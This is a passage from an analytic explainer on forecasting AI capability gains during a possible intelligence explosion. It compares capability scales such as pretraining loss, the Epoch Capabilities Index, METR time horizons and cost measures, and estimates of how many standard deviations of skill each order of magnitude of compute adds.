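This mistake is easy to make because historical estimates often compare models against methods that are many years old, while people describing an explosion usually count its OOMs from the best methods available when it starts. A forecaster who combines the two first has to convert one to the other's baseline, which requires knowing how the newer methods' advantage over the older ones changes with scale.

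## Choosing a capability scale that continues above human level

The worked examples so far have used made-up scores, in which an OOM might add 10 points. An actual forecast needs an established scale, ideally with three properties. Scores should rise smoothly with effective compute, so that forecasters can extend the trend. Equal steps should represent equal improvements, so that going from 150 to 160 is as big an advance as going from 140 to 150. Scores should also remain meaningful above the level of the best humans, where there is nobody to compare the AI with.

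The main candidates are pretraining loss, indices that combine many benchmarks, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and measures based on cost. None of them has all three properties.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls very predictably as compute grows, and measuring it needs no human reference, because the model's predictions are scored against the actual next token in the text. Pachocki proposes that AI companies use this loss to compare their progress and to set limits they wouldn't cross until they could monitor their models better.

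overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values Pachocki disclosed. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. A drop that small doesn't suggest a difference in ability as large as the one between a chatbot and a mathematician. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". People found out which abilities came with each loss only by training the models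 and trying them.

Some text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is either. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Pachocki's essay, notes that near this floor a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in ability. The floor also affects how much compute a drop requires. Under the earlier power law with b = 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 1.2 OOMs of compute if the floor is 0.30, because the removable part of the loss falls from 0.46 to 0.40. If the floor is 0.60, the removable part falls from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes about 4.1 OOMs.

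A bigger problem for forecasting is how much the loss misses by leaving out post-training. Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
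| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models differ by up to 10 points at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out. According to Mowshowitz, the loss on OpenAI's curve barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone who used loss as the only measure of capability would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

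Loss is also hard to measure consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its test set was small.

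The loss is still useful. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Better pretraining seems to produce better models, but a forecaster needs another scale to measure how much better they are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

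Benchmark scores do reflect post-training. The ECI combines them using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who have answered different questions. Ho and colleagues give each model a single number for its capability, and give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope measures how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. The formula is

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

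where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the slope is 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit below it 27%, and a model two units above it 88%. So if one model scores 88% and another 27%, they are three units apart. With enough scores, a computer can find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models can get comparable capability estimates without being run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

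The scale's units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version and scores 150 on the current one (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, converting between the two preserves the relative sizes of gaps, but it makes no sense to call a model with twice the score twice as capable.

The index has no maximum, but the benchmarks do, which limits how well it can measure capability above human level. With a slope of 1, a model five units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%, and a model ten units above it should score 99.995%. On a 500-question test, that is the difference between about three mistakes and none, which a few errors in the answer key would hide. If a model passes every benchmark, its scores show only that its capability is above some minimum.

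To write benchmarks that test abilities beyond any human's, researchers need problems whose solutions people or computers can check even if they can't find them. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these, but good ones are much harder to think of for business strategy or for choosing research directions. An index extended with such problems would increasingly measure the abilities that are easiest to check.

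A milder version of this may already have happened. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and that they focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Companies started making reasoning models at about the same time. This overlap could have exaggerated the index's acceleration in 2024, though Lewis acknowledges that the same pattern fits a real acceleration.

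The sizes of the gaps also depend on using an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis reports that the two versions fitted the data almost equally well, accounting for 86% and 87% of the variation. The choice makes little difference to the overall trend among existing models, but it could matter a lot for models far above the hardest benchmarks, because the two curves differ most near 100%.

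### Time horizon

Time horizon has a more meaningful unit, human working time. METR records how long people take to complete each task, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits

chance of success = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and h is the AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

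It also has a fairly simple relationship with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from

growth rate of horizon = e × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of software efficiency)

where e is roughly the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. If software efficiency grew steadily too, e must have been constant, and the horizon is a power law in effective compute:

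h = k × (effective compute)^e

To test this, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, much as Ho and colleagues did with LLaMA. A single value of e for all 30 data points accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within each group, or 95% after correcting for how the developers had balanced model size against training text. The fit covers about four OOMs of training compute, though the gains levelled off slightly at the highest compute levels. It includes only two model families, and the Qwen horizons are estimated from other benchmarks.

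The paper's forecasts assume that software progress depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. But the power law doesn't rely on that assumption, so forecasters who expect an explosion can still use it.

At one doubling every seven months, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each OOM brings 1.7 doublings, and six OOMs make the horizon about 1,250 times as long. At 15-fold growth a year, six OOMs make it about 430 times as long. The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimates that the horizon grows 5x with each OOM of training compute, or 3.2x using only four GPT models. These figures are probably too high for an OOM of effective compute, because they include whatever better software contributed over the same period.

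At these rates, tasks soon become too long to measure against human baselines. If a system starts with a horizon of one working month, six OOMs would extend it to between 36 and 104 years of full-time work, and nobody can time a person on a task that long. The blog post suggests 100 years as the threshold for a weak superintelligence and 5,000 years for a strong one, but says that the measure breaks down at such lengths.

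The tests would run out even sooner. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the success rate on METR's tasks, so a model that passes half of them is about eight doublings away from passing them all. Six OOMs would bring roughly nine or ten doublings. In a test that METR cites, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) capped models at 2.5 million tokens because their success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a horizon.

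The horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure task length. On tasks taken from METR's work, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it paid to set baselines. At 1.7 doublings per OOM, a factor of ten in the horizon corresponds to almost two OOMs. If the same people set the baseline for every task, the choice of people doesn't affect the growth rate, but it greatly changes when a system reaches a given horizon. And some tasks don't really have a human length. Lewis asks, for example, how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

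The fit can also behave strangely, making a model look less capable because it made fewer mistakes. If the short tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed are changed to successes in the data, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%. Lewis thinks this happens because success rates fall more steeply with task length among long tasks than among short ones, while METR's formula uses one slope for both. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the whole curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

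### Measures based on cost

An AI's score often depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics distinguishes comparing scores at a fixed budget from comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. This distinction is much like the one between frontier gains and catch-up gains. One study cited in the review finds that recent generations of AI have improved mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably. Comparing costs at a fixed score would miss much of this improvement.

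The review also includes the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as people would with the same money. AI agents have tended to beat people on small budgets and lose to them on large ones, so the two perform equally well at some budget in between.

METR tried to find that point in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. METR estimated that each further 1% cut in the time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each entry.

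METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000, including compute, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that survived rechecking, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to accept.

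The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Assuming human work is ten times as expensive lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.8. METR considers its estimate of human effort highly uncertain, so the dollar figures are probably best treated as a demonstration of the method.

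Even with perfect estimates, the expenditure horizon has no finite value once AI beats people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated, which is where forecasts of an explosion usually start.

The ratio of human to AI costs would still work at that point. If people need $2,500 to achieve a 1% gain and an AI needs $25, the AI is 100 times as cost-effective at that task, and this number can keep rising. The ratio fails for results that people couldn't achieve at any price. At that stage, METR suggests measuring AI without a human comparison, for example by how much it spends on each 1% gain in efficiency. But cost alone doesn't measure skill, because a lower cost could come from a smarter system or from an equally smart one that is cheaper to run.

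### Whether any scale has equal steps

Lewis argues that no existing measure of general AI capability has equal steps. The steps can become uneven between the test score and the ability it measures, and again between that ability and what people care about. For example, we can time a footballer's sprint exactly, and running faster helps, but being 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better footballer. Nobody has a unit for how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional.

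Lewis adds that effective compute has the same problem: a tenfold increase doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

Time horizon shows how much the choice of units matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the gain between these two models was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was about 1.3 doublings, which seems far more reasonable. But people are choosing the logarithmic scale for that reason, and the data alone haven't shown that each doubling is an equal step in capability.

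The ECI also sometimes conflicts with people's impressions. On the early version of the scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that there was too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps come largely from the statistical assumptions. Both accounts could be true, and it isn't clear what evidence would decide between them.

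Head-to-head contests come closest to having equal steps. With Elo ratings, the system used in chess, a 100-point advantage means about a 64% chance of winning at any level, and AI systems can keep playing each other after people are no longer useful opponents. But the rating measures winning, which is not quite the same as skill. The best chess engines would almost always draw from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to separate them. Most work also isn't a contest. A model that beats another on coding problems 99.9% of the time may be only slightly better at programming.

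How much an improvement matters also depends on the job. METR's review suggests measuring reliability as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so that going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. That makes sense for an autopilot, where one failure in a hundred is far too many. But Lewis points out that a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even with a low success rate, and that raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% would hardly matter.

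If Lewis is right, forecasters can still say which of two systems is better, as long as the tests are reasonable. They can also say that one gap is much larger than another when the difference is obvious. Lewis's example is that the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland. Forecasters can also predict particular results, such as the time for a NanoGPT run or the number of serious cyberattacks. Lewis thinks economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because people already know why they care about prices and jobs, though these measures are slow to reflect new abilities.

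Equal steps matter less for forecasts within the range of past data. If researchers have seen what models with scores of 30 and 40 can do, they can describe a model that scores 35 without knowing whether the scale is even. Forecasts beyond that range are much riskier because they depend on how the scale is spaced. Suppose a score has risen from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 over three OOMs. Extending the straight line by another three OOMs gives 70. Suppose a second forecaster records the same results as 2, 4, 8 and 16, doubling the number for every 10 points. Both versions rank the models identically. But if the second forecaster assumes that the latest increase of 8 will repeat with each OOM, the forecast is 40, which is only about 53 on the original scale.

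A forecaster has to choose one of these scales, but can try more than one and translate each result into tasks that a system at that level could do. If the results differ as much as 53 and 70, the forecast should include both, since we can't tell from existing models which is right.

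## Estimating how much skill each order of magnitude adds

Scales used to compare humans can also describe a system better than any human. Two such scales are a person's rank within a profession and the number of standard deviations (SDs) by which an exam score lies above or below the average. A forecaster can estimate how far an OOM of effective compute moves an AI along one of these scales, then extend the trend past the best person. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research does this for both scales.

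In Greenblatt's rank model, each OOM improves an AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold. His SD model assumes that skill in a profession follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs of skill. In both models, the AI also becomes somewhat faster and cheaper to copy. Greenblatt prefers the SD model, but he says 1.2 sounds too precise and his real view is "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

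### Going past first place

An AI can't rank higher than first, so Greenblatt imagines several Earths, each with its own version of the profession. Moving from 10th best to best is a tenfold improvement in rank. After another tenfold improvement, the AI is as good as the best person among the people of all ten Earths.

Six OOMs of effective compute improve rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which is about eight OOMs of rank. Greenblatt guesses that when AI research is fully automated, the AI will be about as good as the 10th best human AI researcher. Reaching first place takes one OOM of rank, and the remaining seven make the AI as good as the best researcher across roughly 10 million Earths. In other research fields, he expects the AI to start around 100th, so it ends up as good as the best researcher across about a million Earths.

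The SD model can also be stated in ranks. Greenblatt uses a profession of 2 million people, where the normal distribution gives approximately these positions:

| SDs above the median | Position | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | – |
| 1 | 317,000th | 3x |
| 2 | 45,500th | 7x |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17x |
| 4 | 63rd | 43x |
| 5 | Best on 2 Earths | 110x |
| 6 | Best on 500 Earths | 290x |
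| 7 | Best on 400,000 Earths | 770x |

Each additional SD improves an AI's rank by a larger factor than the one before. For an AI that starts 1.5 SDs above the median, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves its rank about 19-fold, so the two models give nearly the same result. For one that starts 4.5 SDs above, the same gain improves its rank about 570-fold.

The two models' predictions therefore diverge quickly above the level of the best humans. If x is the number of OOMs and a is a constant, the share of people better than the AI falls as 10^(−ax) in the rank model and roughly as 10^(−(ax)²) in the SD model. The next table starts both models from 4.5 SDs, which is about 7th place in the profession.

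| OOMs added | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 SDs (best on 3 Earths) | 5.7 SDs (best on 80 Earths) |
| 3 | 6.1 SDs (best on 1,200 Earths) | 8.1 SDs (best on 2 billion Earths) |
| 6 | 7.4 SDs (best on 9 million Earths) | 11.7 SDs (best on about 10^25 Earths) |

Six OOMs add about 3 SDs in the rank model and 7.2 in the SD model. In the rank model, the gain per OOM also shrinks, from 0.6 SDs for the first to 0.4 for the sixth.

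Greenblatt summarizes the SD result as putting the AI about 6 SDs above the human range. He assumes it starts half an SD below the best people in AI research and one SD below them in other fields. The best of 2 million professionals is 5 SDs above the median professional, so the AI would be above the best person by about that same gap plus one more SD.

### Choosing between the two models

Greenblatt's main argument against the rank model comes from the board game Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could train with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute above where programs first beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a person who could match it.

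This works well at the lower end of his range, where three OOMs in the rank model correspond to only 8,000 Earths, far too few. But eight OOMs correspond to about 26 billion, so at the upper end the rank model also predicts that the program beats the best player on a billion Earths. The argument then depends on the stronger claim that no number of Earths would be enough. That claim is plausible, since human brains have physical limits, but nobody can check it.

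Greenblatt expects the rank model to do better near the top of the human range. The SD model predicts that an AI will go from 63rd place to first in less than one OOM, and from what he knows of past progress, AIs took longer. A forecaster who accepts both judgements would use ranks until the AI matches the best person and SDs afterwards. Greenblatt also notes that other tails are possible, so actual progress could fall outside the range of these two models.

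### Language models on human tests

Most of the evidence for about 1 SD per OOM comes from comparing language models on tests that people also take. A percentile can be converted into SDs if scores are normally distributed. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th is then a gain of about one SD, and so is moving from the 84th to the 98th.

Greenblatt used this method to compare GPT-3.5 with the version of GPT-4 that couldn't read images. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, the US college admissions test, and 1.2 SDs higher on the LSAT, the law school equivalent. On the GRE, the graduate school equivalent, it scored 1.0 SDs higher in the quantitative section and 1.4 SDs higher in the verbal section. It scored 1.9 SDs higher on AP Calculus, an advanced high-school exam.

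These gains average 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that the two models were 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart, because GPT-3.5 probably used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and used it a little less efficiently. That gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, but the results for individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9. The compute gap is also only an outside estimate.

The size of an SD also depends on who takes the exam. The SAT compares a model with teenagers applying to university, and none of these exams compares it with research scientists. If researchers vary only half as much as SAT-takers in the ability the SAT measures, one SD among SAT-takers would be two SDs among researchers, and the exams would understate the gain. But research may depend mostly on abilities the SAT doesn't measure, in which case exam results are weak evidence of research skill. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs from the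 general population with SDs from professions, but thinks other errors are larger.

Greenblatt finds similar gains in OpenAI's reasoning models. o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1, on both Codeforces (a programming contest site) and AIME (an American mathematics competition). OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that o1 and o1-preview were also about an OOM apart in compute. He also says the gaps fit the SD model better than the rank model. These results are the only evidence from language models that helps to choose between the two.

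The estimate depends on which compute is counted as having grown tenfold. Greenblatt counts the effective compute used for reinforcement learning, which may have been a small part of the total. If it was a tenth of o1's training compute, increasing it tenfold would have made the whole run only 1.9 times as large, an increase of 0.28 OOMs. A gain of 1 SD would then imply about 3.6 SDs per OOM of total compute. But a developer could only do this once or twice before reinforcement learning took up most of the run, and after that each tenfold increase would require a full OOM of total compute. Reinforcement learning also works best in programming and competition mathematics.

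### IQ points

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a different method and gets a much higher rate. It compares how quickly AIs go from failing a benchmark to passing it with how quickly people go from getting an IQ question wrong to getting it right as their IQ rises.

A person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AIs typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark over about one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. If the two changes are equivalent, an OOM is worth about 50 IQ points. One standard deviation (SD) is 15 IQ points, so this is about 3.3 SDs per OOM. The essay's range is 25 to 100 points per OOM, or 1.7 to 6.7 SDs.

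This comparison is clever, but it assumes that AIs and people find the same questions hard. It also compares single questions with whole benchmarks, which usually mix easy and hard problems and so take longer to pass. This second problem would make 50 points an underestimate.

Actual IQ tests of AIs suggest a lower rate. The essay cites TrackingAI, a project that tests models on questions it tries to keep out of their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At one OOM a year, that is 1 to 1.3 SDs per OOM, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

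The essay treats this as a lower bound because AI skills are uneven. Suppose a model can already answer every question in one half of a test. It can then improve only on the other half, so its total score rises half as fast as its score on that half. This is a fair point, though an AI doing real work would have uneven skills too.

### Brain size

Greenblatt also uses variation in human brain size. A brain that is one SD larger has about 12% more volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs more IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 steps of 12%, since 1.12^20 is roughly 10. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, an OOM of compute corresponds to 20 × 0.3, or about 6 SDs of IQ.

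Greenblatt then lowers this figure. Under Chinchilla's rule, ten times the training compute makes a model only about three times as large. If a larger brain is like a larger model, that cuts the estimate to 3 SDs per OOM. A larger brain might also have more synapses per unit of volume, in which case a 12% larger brain would have more than 12% extra compute. If compute grows with the square of brain size, the estimate is again 3 SDs. For growth halfway between linear and quadratic, he gives 5, although his figure of 19% more compute per SD works out at about 4.

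Another reason for caution is that a brain ten times as large uses ten times the energy and compute all the time, while an AI trained with ten times the compute needs only about three times as much compute to run. Some people may also have both larger brains and higher IQs because of a third factor, such as being younger or having fewer harmful mutations, rather than because the extra size raises IQ. On the other hand, developers can add data as they enlarge a model, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't receive more education.

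Greenblatt estimates 2 to 6 SDs per OOM from this evidence. He gives it little weight, but it raises his overall estimate slightly. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate as it becomes more capable.

The figure deserves even less weight than that. A range of six standard deviations in brain size covers nearly everyone but spans only a twofold difference in volume. The calculation extrapolates a weak correlation within that range to a tenfold difference, which is far outside it.

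### Go and chess

Games are the best place to look for progress above human level, since Elo ratings can go higher than the best human player's. Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating rose from 2400, around the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human.

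If between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously, the gain is about 1.9 standard deviations. It took a little under three times the compute, or about 0.43 orders of magnitude, which implies roughly 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

Greenblatt thinks this is too high. Training runs usually make smaller adjustments over time, which can make a model improve quickly late in a run, and comparing two moments in the same run confuses this effect with the benefit of more compute. The network may also have been the wrong size for so short a run. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, crossed the human range much more slowly. He estimates 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, or closer to 1 if the program plays without searching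 through possible moves.

Chess suggests a lower rate. In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. Programs took roughly forty years to get from 1300 to 2800. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about a million times as fast over that period, or six OOMs. Suppose the 2,000 points between a beginner and the champion cover about 8 SDs. The programs' 1,500-point gain is then about 6 SDs, or 1 SD per OOM of hardware. The gain per OOM of effective compute was smaller, because programmers were also improving the software.

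The 8 SDs are a guess, and chess programs at that time used their compute to search for moves during a game, not to learn beforehand. Progress also differs between games. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* estimates that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range, compared with four for chess, which would be half as many OOMs at the same rate of hardware growth.

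None of these figures measures how many standard deviations (SDs) of skill each order of magnitude adds above the level of the best human. AlphaGo Zero only just passed that level during the hours Greenblatt examined, and the chess figures stop at it. Elo ratings can extend beyond the human range, but converting them to SDs requires assuming that an SD equals the same number of Elo points there as it does within the range.

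### The slope of research taste

AI companies care more about skill at research than skill at games. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, models research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much value from the same experiment compute.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the group's Eli Lifland explains that each OOM of software efficiency in the model adds m OOMs of research taste. The group calculates m from estimates of how much better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one, and how fast an AI's taste will move through this range as effective compute grows. The first estimate comes mostly from surveys. For the second, nobody has a good record of AI research taste, so the group looked at how fast AIs crossed the human range in other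 domains and combined the results.

A formula in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) implies a median m of 0.248, so each OOM of effective compute multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.8. The model also assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. That is 0.57 OOMs of taste over 3.1 SDs, or about 0.18 per SD. Dividing 0.248 by this gives about 1.35 SDs for each OOM of effective compute.

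This is close to Greenblatt's 1.2, though he counts SDs in a field of 2 million, while the AI Futures Project counts them among researchers at one company. The difference may not matter much, because Greenblatt puts the distance from a company's median employee to its best few researchers at about 3 SDs of the wider field, almost the same as the 3.1 here.

The exact slope has a large effect on the forecast. In the median case, improving software by one OOM takes 0.315 OOMs more cumulative research effort. Better taste alone therefore makes progress speed up if m is above 0.315, but below that progress slows down unless compute or something else helps. With an m of 0.248, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. A slope of around 1.7 SDs per OOM, instead of 1.35, would be enough to reverse this.

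AI Futures Project's simulations allow for this uncertainty, and progress from taste alone speeds up in 38% of them. The group's AI 2027 forecast had each doubling taking about two-thirds as long as the one before. The group attributes most of the change since then to using historical data on how fast AIs crossed the human range. Using this data is better than relying on intuition, as the earlier forecast did, but it only works if taste improves in the same way as the skills in the data. As Lifland told AXRP, both parts of m are still very uncertain.

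| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Gain from six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.8–1.2 | 5–7 SDs |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 | 6 SDs |
| IQ tests of AIs, 2024–2026 | 1–1.3 | 6–8 SDs |
| Chess programs | Up to about 1 | Up to 6 SDs |
| Research taste in the AI Futures model | About 1.35 | 8 SDs |
| Difficulty of IQ questions | 1.7–6.7 | 10–40 SDs |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 12–24 SDs |
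| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 12–36 SDs |

Nearly all the rates around 1 come from comparing different AI systems, while the higher ones come from a single training run, human brains or the design of IQ tests. The rates around 1 are better evidence for language models. Greenblatt's 1.2 is reasonable for a forecaster who expects current trends to continue, but a new kind of AI might improve at a rate closer to those in the last three rows.

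### Counting median-to-best gaps

Greenblatt also estimates the gain without using OOMs. Suppose that at the normal pace of progress, AI took two years to go from matching the median employee of an AI company to matching its best few researchers. Five years of progress would then cover that distance two and a half times. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it, that distance is 3 SDs, and the total gain is 7.5 SDs.

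This result is very close to the 7.2 SDs from his main method, but it isn't independent support for it, because the two years are a made-up input. At 1.2 OOMs a year, two years is 2.4 OOMs, so assuming that AI gains 3 SDs in that time is the same as assuming 1.25 SDs per OOM. If AI took four years to gain those 3 SDs, the result would be 3.75 SDs, and if it took one year, the result would be 15 SDs.

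A more realistic figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that human researchers would need about five years to close this gap through software alone. If software supplies half of normal progress, that equals two and a half years of overall progress, so five years of overall progress would cover two gaps, or 6 SDs. The gain would be somewhat larger because they also assume that the company hires nobody new.

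The forecaster also has to correct for any help that AI gave while it was crossing the gap. In the earlier example, this correction reduced the estimate from 7.5 SDs to 5 SDs, or 1.7 gaps.

The method will be most useful once AI research is fully automated, because a company can then measure how long its models took to get from median to best and replace the guess with that number. It can also apply the method to anything that varies smoothly across its staff, such as how much progress a researcher gets from a fixed amount of compute, without converting it to SDs.

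### Whether SDs mean anything above the human range

In the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one commenter calculates that the most able person alive should be about 6.4 SDs above average. Greenblatt guesses that human variation reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs above the median without aggressive genetic engineering. If he is right, an AI at 11 SDs would be more able than anyone in a human population of any size.

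Greenblatt answers that the Earths are only an illustration, and that some underlying quality makes some people better at research than others. More effective compute could increase that quality beyond the level human biology reaches. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that because tiny physical differences between human brains lead to huge differences in research taste, even brains of about our size and structure are probably far from the best possible. This is a good argument against a ceiling just above the best human, but it doesn't show how many OOMs an AI would need to get any particular distance above that level.

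A harder problem is that Greenblatt converts percentiles into SDs, which makes skill look normally distributed whatever its real distribution. In the same LessWrong discussion, a participant suggests that the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen and a median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between a median person and someone of very low ability. If that is roughly right, equal steps in SDs are not equal steps in chess ability. IQ has a similar weakness. According to *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, scores based on people's ranks and scores based on the difficulty of questions agree well between about 70 and 145, but there isn't enough good data above 145, which is only 3 SDs above average.

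AI skills are also much more uneven than human ones. A person who is 4 SDs above the median at programming is usually good at planning experiments too, because people tend to learn these skills together. Greenblatt expects that AIs may be far better than top experts at some parts of the job by the time they match them overall. A single number of SDs would average over these differences.

Research taste seems to be one of the weaker skills. Anthropic tested how well models' judgements of AI safety research proposals matched those of human researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, below the human researchers, although models of its generation do far better than most people on the exams in Greenblatt's comparison. If taste limits how fast research goes, SDs gained on exams will overstate the gain in research until taste catches up. A forecaster can allow for this by applying the rate to each skill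 separately, from its own starting point. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, an AI that is level with the best researchers at programming but 3 SDs behind them in taste would need 2.5 of its six OOMs to catch up in taste. It would finish 4.2 SDs ahead in taste, compared with 7.2 SDs in programming.

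## Dividing the gain among copies, speed and skill

A company can use better software to create a more skilled AI, to run more copies of the AI it already has, or to make each copy faster. Forecasters have to specify how much of the gain goes to each use.

The simplest choice is to use the whole gain to run more copies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does this in an example where artificial researchers are as capable as human ones. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little more than a year. The paper notes that the real number may be lower, because some of that growth comes from buying hardware. It also assumes that ten times the effective compute can run ten times as many copies, which is only sometimes true.

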